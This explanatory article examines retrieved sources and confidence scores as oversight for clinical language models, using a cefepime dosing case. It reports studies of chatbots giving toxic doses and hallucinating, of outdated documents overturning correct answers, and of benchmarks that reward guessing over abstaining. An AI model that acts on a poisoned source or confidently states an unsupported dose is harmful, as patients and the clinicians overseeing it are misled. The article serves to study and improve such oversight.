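# Retrieved Sources and Confidence Scores as Oversight for Clinical Language Models

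## What retrieved sources and confidence scores are meant to do

Clinical language models are computer programs that answer medical questions in ordinary prose. Developers often add two safeguards, retrieved sources and confidence scores, to help clinicians catch bad answers before they reach patients. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection, such as guidelines or journal articles, and adds passages from it to the model's input so that the answer can cite them. A confidence score is a number, word or colour that shows the user how likely the answer is to be right. Hybrid oversight combines such machine checks with review by a clinician, who makes the decision.

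Suppose a physician is treating a 25-year-old, 60 kg woman whose kidneys are failing. She has passed no urine for 24 hours, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has doubled since yesterday. She needs the antibiotic cefepime. Too low a dose may leave her infection untreated, and too high a dose can harm her nervous system. The physician types the case into a clinical RAG tool, which answers clinicians' questions from retrieved sources, and gets a fluent paragraph with a dose, three citations and a "high confidence" label.

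The citations let the physician check in a few minutes whether the sources exist and whether the cited passages support the dose. If the label's maker has calibrated it, so that stated confidence matches how often answers are right, most answers with this label are correct, but this woman's answer may be one of the wrong ones. The physician still has to open a source, see whether it covers a patient who passes no urine and is not on dialysis, compare its dose with the one on the screen, consider whatever nobody typed into the tool, and decide.

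*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available chatbots on three cases, including this patient's, between July and September 2025. Six investigators each entered all three cases, which gave 18 first answers per chatbot, and the group compared the doses with its own consensus reading of the literature. Agreement averaged 63% and ranged from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a clinical RAG tool. Microsoft's Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, a dose the investigators singled out as potentially toxic.

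Real citations did not guarantee a correct dose. Every source that ChatGPT cited existed, yet its doses agreed with the consensus only half the time. Perplexity's sources were all real and suited to the patient's age and condition, and its doses agreed 69% of the time. Expressions of uncertainty were no better a guide. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and also reached 69% agreement, but a warning on every answer doesn't help a physician decide which ones to check. The test is small, its models are a year old, and the results depend on the reference used for comparison. OpenEvidence's agreement fell from 94% to 72% when its doses were compared with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

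### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model answers a question by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. They then use people's ratings to steer its output towards answers that people find helpful. Neither stage of training gives the model a way to check a claim against the world. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content, and that both are equally fluent.

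Because the program draws its tokens by chance, it can also give different doses for the same question. Hambrick and colleagues found that when one investigator asked the same chatbot three times, the daily dose varied on average by 50% of the lowest recommendation for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, describe their chatbots' answers as highly reproducible, but they compared overall quality scores from two sessions eight days apart, and answers with different doses can earn similar scores.

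One might suppose that false statements come from false training text, and that a cleaner library would cure them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that errors would remain even if the training text contained none. Their argument treats the model as a classifier that sorts possible responses into valid and invalid, according to how probable the model makes each one. They then prove a lower bound on how often it generates errors:

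error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous responses, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the first stage of training tends to keep small. So if a model cannot distinguish valid statements from invalid ones on some subject, it will generate false ones. Unlike spelling, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn. In a simplified setting, the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to a model that has only been through the first stage of training, and later stages can lower the error rate.

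The right antibiotic dose for a toddler on an unusual dialysis setting is probably more like a birthday than like spelling, because it rarely appears in training data. Some evidence for this comes from Barbonus and colleagues, who collected 1,600 chatbot answers in October 2024 about the medicines of 100 geriatric patients. For three of the four chatbots, answer quality fell as kidney function fell, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.36. These correlations are modest, and the models are now two years old. Only eight of the patients had severely reduced kidney function, and none had kidney failure. Questions about sicker patients are also harder for reasons other than scarce training data.

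Scoring makes this problem worse because most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance *p* of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. If benchmarks deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often, but accuracy counts an abstention the same as an error.

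Retrieval can supply a fact that the training text mentioned once or never. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adds that it can also compensate for outdated training data and give a model access to a hospital's own guidelines. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. A model can also misread the right passage after retrieving it. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that such tools move the checking problem elsewhere rather than remove it.

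### False, unsupported and incomplete answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the given sources do not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives an example of a statement that is true but unfaithful. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination relative to that passage.

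Both can occur in the cefepime case. The tool might correctly copy a dose from a retrieved table for patients with healthy kidneys, so the source supports the answer but the dose is wrong for this woman. Or it might give the right dose and attach a paper about another drug. A reader who compares the answer with the source will catch the mismatched paper, but won't catch the wrong table without also checking whether the source fits the patient.

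Published hallucination rates often combine different kinds of error. Huang's (2026) review of 11 studies, *Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments*, counts an output as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the available evidence or cannot be verified against trusted sources. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) divides hallucinations into seven categories, including false or outdated medical facts, fabricated citations and distortion of the context the user provided. A tool could do well in one category and badly in another, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the graders counted.

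Answers can also fail by what they leave out. An error of commission is a harmful recommendation, such as 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient whose kidneys have stopped working. An error of omission is the lack of a recommendation the patient needs, such as blood tests to monitor the drug level. In the test by Hambrick and colleagues, only two of 108 answers left out such monitoring, but eight of Claude's 18 did not mention toxicity. Huang describes answers in which every sentence is correct but the advice is still unsafe, because they dwell on rare complications and omit the first-line treatment. Automatic detectors do poorly on such answers. Citations are also of limited use, since they attach only to sentences the answer contains.

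### When clinicians accept or reject advice

Whether a bad answer does harm depends on what the clinician does with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues formally define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their definition in full. In that definition, omission and commission errors are the user's. A user who misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm makes an omission error, and one who follows a wrong instruction makes a commission error.

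Both occur in prescribing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment with software that raises alerts about unsafe prescriptions. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was right and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to raise an alert it should have, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. These omission errors matter for confidence labels because a physician can easily take "high confidence" as the absence of an alarm. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites another case, in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, a quarter of the time.

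Rejecting everything is no cure. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis from an AI system, with possibly fatal results. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that the user must be able to tell right advice from wrong and must act on the difference. The usual classification, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out, has four cells:

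| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If a physician accepts every answer from a tool that is right 95% of the time, 95% of those decisions fall in an "appropriate" cell of the table, even though the physician judged none of the answers. Only the bottom row shows whether the physician can spot an error.

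It also ignores what the physician would have done unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the user's decision before and after the advice and calculates two measures. Relative AI-reliance is how often users switched to the advice when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their decision when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. Our unquestioning physician would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Both measures require a recorded initial decision, which clinicians may not have if they open a tool because they don't know the dose.

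### The links between a source and a safer decision

The two safeguards can prevent the cefepime overdose only if several steps succeed in sequence. Each step can fail on its own, and showing that they work requires different kinds of evidence.

| Link | How it could fail in the cefepime case | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the right source | It returns a table for healthy kidneys | Benchmarks with known relevant passages |
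| The answer follows the source | The dose differs from the one in the cited paper | Audits that compare each statement with its citation |
| The score is low when the answer is wrong | "High confidence" appears beside a toxic dose | Comparison of scores with graded answers |
| The clinician notices a warning or a mismatch | The physician reads only the dose | Experiments that vary the display |
| The clinician checks | The physician opens none of the citations | Usage logs and observation of practice |
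| The clinician corrects the error | The physician sees the conflict and orders the dose anyway | Randomised trials that measure final decisions, with some answers known to be wrong |

A benchmark of the model alone can test only the first three links, since no clinician takes part. Much of the research tests no more than these. Yang and colleagues found that 112 (48%) of the 235 medical RAG studies that reported their evaluation methods used automated measures alone, and that only 24 of the 251 studies in their review addressed safety. When people do evaluate these systems, they mostly grade answers for accuracy, completeness or fluency. Graders are told to look for faults, so they may catch a wrong dose that a physician treating a patient on a ward might miss.

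An improvement at an early step does not necessarily carry through to the end. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. A tool with better retrieval makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of those that remain because the tool is more reliable.

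## How an answer is built from retrieved clinical sources

A clinical RAG tool takes several steps to turn the physician's question about cefepime into a cited answer, and each step can fail without any visible sign in the answer.

RAG dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). It joined two kinds of memory: what a model had absorbed in training, and an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One version calculated the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

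p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor is larger for passages that match the question better, and the second is the probability of the answer given the question and the passage. Developers could update the system's facts by replacing the index, without retraining the model. The standard medical pipeline that Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* is simpler, putting all the chosen passages into one prompt instead of computing a weighted sum.

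In *Almanac*, Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023) built one of the first such systems for clinicians. It searched only websites they had selected. Physicians rated its answers to 130 clinical questions an average of 18 percentage points higher for factuality than ChatGPT's, but preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time.

Retrieval gives the model rare or recent facts. It should also reduce hallucinations by narrowing the model's task. For example, the model can read a dose from a retrieved page instead of recalling it, and the physician can check the same page. These benefits depend on the right passage reaching the model.

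### Choosing and splitting the documents

Developers first decide what the tool can search. Of the 251 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 90 used biomedical research collections such as PubMed, 68 used clinical guidelines and 34 used patients' records. PubMed has case reports on nearly everything, along with decades of outdated advice. A hospital's own antibiotic guideline might serve the physician better, but 184 of the 229 studies that named their data source used only public data. If no document in the collection covers a patient who passes no urine and is not on dialysis, no later step can make up for the gap.

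The developers then split each document into passages, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) split 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 passages in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*. Zakka and colleagues used passages of 1,000 tokens and followed the article's sections where they could.

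Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a monograph gives a table of cefepime doses by estimated kidney function, and two paragraphs later warns that the estimate is unreliable while creatinine is still rising. If the table and the warning fall into different passages, the search may return only the table. For a patient whose creatinine is rising, the model would copy the table correctly and cite it accurately, but the monograph warns against using the table for that patient. Splitting at section headings or letting passages overlap makes this less likely, but some exceptions are ten pages away from their rule.

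### Finding and ranking passages

Keyword search usually relies on the BM25 formula, which gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words ("cefepime") earn more points than common ones ("patient"). Each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the last, and the formula corrects for the passage's length. BM25 works well for drug names, but if the physician types "no urine output", it can miss a passage that uses only the medical term, "anuria".

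Embedding search copes better with synonyms. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,536 of them in Almanac), and its training makes texts with similar content get similar vectors. The tool computes the passages' vectors in advance and compares each with the question's vector by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with a passage at (4, 3), and of 15/25 = 0.60 with a passage at (5, 0). Zakka and colleagues set a minimum similarity of 0.83. If no passage reached it, they prompted the model to state that it had too little information to answer.

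Of the studies in the review by Yang and colleagues that reported a search method, 84% used embeddings alone, 5% used keywords alone and 11% used both. Using both seems sensible for drug doses, since the drug's exact name matters and clinicians describe the patient's condition in many different ways. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, run both searches and merge the results by reciprocal rank fusion. BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, so this method ignores the scores and uses only each passage's rank in the two lists. In its usual form:

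score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Two passages from the cefepime search might come out like this:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cefepime dose table | 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 |
| Cefepime in patients who pass no urine | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |

The second passage scores slightly higher. Without the 60, the general table would score higher, at 1.2 to 1.0. The constant shrinks the advantage of first place, so agreement between the two searches counts for more than a top rank in one of them. The drawback is that a passage that ranks first in the keyword search but is missing from the embedding results scores only 0.0164, below a passage that ranks 50th in both lists (0.0182).

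Some tools then rerank the top candidates with a slower model that processes the question and a passage together. This model is more likely to account for a detail such as "patients on dialysis only", which embedding search can easily miss because it computes the vectors for the question and the passage separately before comparing them.

### Why a close match can be weak evidence

Cosine similarity measures whether a passage is about the same topic as the question. "Stents prevent heart attacks in stable angina" and "stents do not prevent heart attacks in stable angina" are about the same topic, so they can score similarly even though they contradict each other. A report on one patient who passed no urine can also outrank a careful study of 200 patients with "renal impairment" because its wording is closer to the physician's.

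This matters most after a medical reversal, when rigorous trials overturn an accepted treatment. *Behind the Magic*, by Alex Knapp in Sensible Medicine, gives the example of opening a blocked heart artery with a stent in people with stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. The COURAGE trial challenged this practice, and the later ISCHEMIA trial strengthened the challenge. But in the years just after COURAGE, a search would still have found more papers for stenting than against it.

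Suppose there were 40 papers for stenting and 4 against, all equally similar to the question, and the tool picked ten. On average, about nine of the ten would favour stenting. About 34% of the time, the model would receive no opposing paper, and its answer would look well sourced.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Contradictions in Context* that ranking does not filter out such conflicts. They collected PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 for questions about medicines and used an automatic classifier to score how strongly each abstract contradicted the others retrieved for the same question. Of the abstracts with low ranking scores, 29% fell in the most contradictory band, compared with 30% of those with middle scores and 26% of those with top scores.

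The effect on answers is less clear. Javadi and colleagues gave five models either the most similar abstracts or the most contradictory ones. They report that ROUGE-1, which measures the words an answer shares with a reference text, was 18.2% lower on average with the contradictory set, but the scores in their results table imply a drop of about 12%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the *least* contradictory abstracts, so most of the drop probably came from using less relevant text. Sensible Medicine cites the study as showing that accuracy drops by up to 20%, but word overlap doesn't measure accuracy, because two answers that differ only in the dose share almost every word.

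A ranking can account for evidence quality. *META-RAG* (2025) describes one that scores each article from 1 to 7 by publication type, adds up to a point for recency and then has a language model judge the study's rigour, including its randomisation and risk of bias. This should place a case report below a trial. It helps less with the cefepime question if nobody has run a trial on patients like this woman.

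### When the model's memory and the passage disagree

Prompts often tell the model to rely on the retrieved passages. Javadi and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied abstracts and to reply "insufficient evidence" if those were not enough. But the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This can help a clinician when retrieval misses the answer, but it also means that a dose can come from the model's training and still appear above a list of sources.

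The system sometimes misses a good passage. In *From Data to Decisions* (2025), Genovese, Prabha and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 30 questions about burns from two sets of 30 papers, after checking that the papers contained the answers. When asked how to treat extensive full-thickness burns, the model's answer was that the text had no information on them, although the text described the standard treatment. Another answer recommended early laser treatment for burn scars but left out the source's time frame, "within weeks and months of injury". The model is now old. Genovese and colleagues also suspect that the splitting and ranking steps caused the errors, in which case the right passage may never have reached the model.

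Ning and colleagues warn that models tend to rely on memory even when the retrieved evidence is accurate. More recent results suggest that following a bad passage is at least as serious a problem. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which accepted guidance or rules had changed, 87 of them medical. One is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers took the questions each model answered correctly without retrieval and asked them again with one outdated document. With no instruction to follow the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

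Stronger models were also vulnerable to outdated documents. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. The open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were able to use retrieved text, following up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, but they used outdated text too.

Developers who tell the model to follow its sources protect against errors in its memory but make errors in the sources more dangerous. The exact rates may differ in real tools, since each test document was a single line with a flat recommendation, and real guidelines are longer and more hedged.

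Printing the date on a document does little to help models recognize outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals of clinical advice and showed models the same old evidence twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, and the answers barely changed. When the prompt also said when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. So large models can use an expiry date, but someone has to record it because they rarely work one out from a publication date.

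Ranking newer documents higher is an easier fix. In the same paper, it cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. Newer documents are also not always more valid, and a decades-old study of how slowly cefepime leaves the body without working kidneys may still be the best available.

The order of the passages also affects the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports tests of six openly available models on biomedical questions. Swapping the order of a correct document and a contradictory one changed both the models' answers and their confidence. A difference as small as 0.0323 versus 0.0318 between two passages' scores in the merging step could therefore affect the dose shown on the screen.

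### Attaching citations and checking claims

Tools attach citations in one of two ways, and a reader usually can't tell which. In the first, used in the system of Ning and colleagues, the prompt labels each passage, and the model generates a label along with the sentence the passage is meant to support. The cited passage was in the input when the model generated the sentence, so it could have influenced what the model wrote. But because the model also generates the label, the label can point to the wrong passage.

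In the second, the tool generates the answer first and then searches for a source to match each sentence. The source may support the sentence, but the tool didn't use it to write the sentence. If the model gets a dose wrong, the search can still find a reputable paper to cite for it. A paper on cefepime in kidney failure matches a sentence with a tenfold dosing error almost as well as it matches the correct sentence, because both sentences are about the same topic.

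The tool can also check the answer's claims by splitting it into single statements and passing each one, with its cited passage, to a classifier that estimates whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the answer gives a once-daily dose for this woman, and the cited passage gives the same dose for patients on dialysis. A good classifier should flag the difference between the patients, but a crude one may pass the claim because the doses match.

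Even a perfect check of an answer against its retrieved sources would pass a dose copied correctly from an outdated guideline. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 health care studies and found that only 47 evaluated the search on its own and only 22 checked claims against evidence in fine detail.

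### Searching more than once

The pipeline described so far searches once, so the answer depends a lot on how the physician words the question. The systematic review *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* calls this design "naive RAG". Most medical systems still worked this way when *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) proposed letting the model ask follow-up queries.

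In a study by Kim and colleagues, medical experts judged only 22% of retrieved passages relevant. The researchers recommend rewriting the question before the search and filtering out irrelevant passages afterward. For the cefepime case, a rewritten query might be "cefepime dose, acute kidney injury, anuria, not on dialysis".

Another variant stores knowledge as a graph that links drugs, conditions and effects, and retrieves paths through the graph, either alongside passages or instead of them. This could retrieve a dose together with its exception, if whoever builds the graph records the link between them. Zhao and colleagues found 27 graph-based studies, only six of which evaluated how well the graph had been built.

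Ning and colleagues go furthest in combining repeated search with verification. A first model, the verifier, examines the top 32 documents and tries to write a chain of reasoning in which every statement cites one of them. If it can't, it describes what is missing, and the system adds that description to the next query. In the cefepime case, the first search might return only dialysis tables. The verifier would report that none of them covers a patient off dialysis, and the second search would look for a source that does. Once the verifier succeeds, a second model writes the answer from the verified reasoning alone.

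To train the verifier, Ning and colleagues paired good outputs with several kinds of bad ones, such as citing a similar document that does not support the claim, or refusing when the evidence was sufficient. The needless refusals matter because a verifier that learned only to avoid unsupported claims could do well by refusing everything.

The system allows three rounds. If the last one also fails, it answers from the model's memory. That makes sense on the multiple-choice benchmarks that Ning and colleagues used, where a guess can score points that a refusal can't, but a physician about to order cefepime would be better off if the system refused to answer.

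## How a confidence score is computed and what it refers to

A "high confidence" label beside the cefepime dose could refer to the dose, the citation or the research behind the citation. Tools measure these in different ways, and each score can be high even when the dose is wrong for this woman.

| What the signal refers to | How a tool can measure it | How it can look good beside a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
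| Whether the answer is correct | The model's probabilities, or agreement among repeated answers | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Whether the source supports the answer | Comparison of each claim with the cited passage | The passage is about patients with healthy kidneys |
| How strong the evidence is | Grading of the cited studies | The trials were excellent but enrolled nobody like her |

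Some displays present text similarity as certainty that an answer is correct. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) describes a general-purpose RAG system that shows users a certainty score. In its fullest version, the score is the average of the cosine similarities between the question and the retrieved text, the retrieved text and the answer, and the answer and the question. The prompt instructs the model to treat a low similarity between the retrieved text and the answer as low certainty that the answer is factually correct. But a tenfold dosing error would barely lower these similarities. A physician who saw "92% certain" on such a display would probably read it as a 92% chance that the dose is right.

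### EvidenceGrade and the strength of the evidence

In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the published evidence behind each answer. It builds on GRADE, the evidence-rating framework used by the World Health Organization and by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. In GRADE, "certainty" refers to the estimated effect of a treatment. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that a "high" rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably markedly different.

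According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, which relies on the company's account, the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, weighing their design, their consistency and how directly they apply to the question. The result is a letter:

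| Grade | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable study designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D | Case reports, preclinical data, or reasoning from biological mechanism |
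| U | The system cannot assign a grade |

Fierce Healthcare describes one final letter grade for the evidence behind an answer, but TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that each cited paper gets its own grade. If an answer combines a well-studied choice of antibiotic with a poorly studied dose, a single A could hide the weak evidence for the dose.

It's also hard to show that an automatic grade is correct. BMJ Best Practice warns that nobody can apply GRADE mechanically and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. OpenEvidence calls its feature a starting point and a complement to formal reviews. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GRADE Working Group, which maintains the framework, is developing its own automated rater.

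An answer can correctly earn an A and still recommend a dangerous dose. Suppose strong trials and a current guideline support 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for severe infections in patients with healthy kidneys. The tool retrieves the guideline, copies the dose and cites it accurately. EvidenceGrade accounts for how directly the evidence applies, but only to the question the physician typed. If the physician left out that the patient has passed no urine for 24 hours, the answer could deserve its A even though the dose would poison her. A small study of patients like her could earn a low grade while supporting the right dose.

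*From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026), published by the medical search engine Trip Database, describes two separate scores, each from 1 to 3. One rates the strength of the evidence. The other rates whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions. Its example is a question about whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The evidence scored 1 because the search found almost no direct evidence. The answer scored 3 because it explained the chemical difference and made the lack of direct evidence clear.

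### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score for whether an answer is right is well calibrated if its percentages match how often answers are right, and it discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a tool has answered 100 questions whose answers are known. It showed 95% confidence on 60 answers, of which 51 (85%) were right, and 70% confidence on the other 40, of which 30 (75%) were right.

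Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by their stated confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, give the usual formula, in which *B* is a group of answers and *N* is the total number:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |share right in B − average confidence in B|

For the 100 answers, this comes to 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.08. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory, so 0.08 looks fairly good.

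The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(51 × 0.05² + 9 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.30² + 10 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.16

Lower is better. The nine wrong answers at 95% contribute just over half of the total, because squaring punishes confident errors heavily.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 81 right and 19 wrong answers form 1,539 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 510 of them, the two tie in 759, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 270:

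AUROC = (510 + 759/2) / 1,539 = 0.58

A coin toss would get 0.5. If the physician checked all 40 answers marked 70%, those would include 10 of the 19 errors. The other nine, all marked 95%, would reach the ward unchecked. Checking 40 answers at random would include 7.6 errors on average.

A label of 81% on every answer would score better than the tool on two of the three measures, with a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.154, slightly below the tool's 0.159. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical scores don't help a physician choose which answers to check. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool that put 20% on every right answer and 10% on every wrong one would get a perfect 1, even though its scores would be poorly calibrated. Physicians need discrimination to choose which answers to check, and calibration to decide whether 95% is safe enough to skip the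 check.

### Token probabilities and stated percentages

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence. Sixteen of them need access to the model's internals, such as its token probabilities, which some commercial developers don't provide.

The simplest method uses the probability the model assigns to the answer's token. On a multiple-choice question, if the model gives "B" a probability of 0.91, the score is 91%. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probability anyway. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues collected these probabilities from nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. They had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not offer token probabilities when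 the study began in 2024.

Token probabilities work less well on a paragraph. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 100 tokens at 0.99 each give only 0.37. Developers can average over the tokens instead, but then a doubtful dose barely changes the score if dozens of other words are easy to predict. A model may also split its probability between equivalent wordings, such as "once daily" and "every 24 hours", which lowers the score even when it gives other schedules little probability. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, a score based on token probabilities separated correct from incorrect open-ended diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.67.

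A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates "95%" in the same way as any other text, so the number need not match how often the model is right. The models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong, usually in multiples of five. The AUROC of the stated percentages ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the token probabilities.

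A variant called P(True) combines the two. The model generates several answers, receives the list along with its most probable answer, and labels that answer true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "true". This method requires several extra generations and still relies on the model's own knowledge to catch its mistakes.

All these methods can fail to detect that the physician hasn't supplied enough information. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient who has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A badly designed assistant is 98% confident of appendicitis and proposes surgery. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, and the assistant switches to a urinary tract infection with 95% confidence. A better assistant starts with lower confidence, asks questions, and reaches 90% for gastroenteritis after learning that the patient's family fell ill after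 the same lunch.

MedConf generates a provisional diagnosis, retrieves reference text about that disease and turns it into a list of typical symptoms. The model then marks whether the patient's information supports, contradicts or leaves open each symptom, and a weighted sum of these marks gives the confidence score. This requires an extra search and several more model calls, and a poor search would distort the list. But unlike a bare percentage, the marked list shows the clinician which symptoms to ask about.

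### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

In the dosing test by Hambrick and colleagues, chatbots often gave different doses when the same investigator repeated a question. A tool can use this variation to compute a confidence score. It generates, say, ten answers to the same question and reports the share that agree with the most common one. If seven of ten give the same dose, the confidence is 70%. This works without access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation and needs some way to decide which answers are the same.

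Semantic entropy refines this idea by measuring how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate several answers to the same question, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement, so "2 g once a day" and "2,000 mg every 24 hours" should end up together.
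3. Compute each group's share *p* of the total, either from the token probabilities or by counting answers.
4. Compute the entropy, SE = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers about cefepime fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

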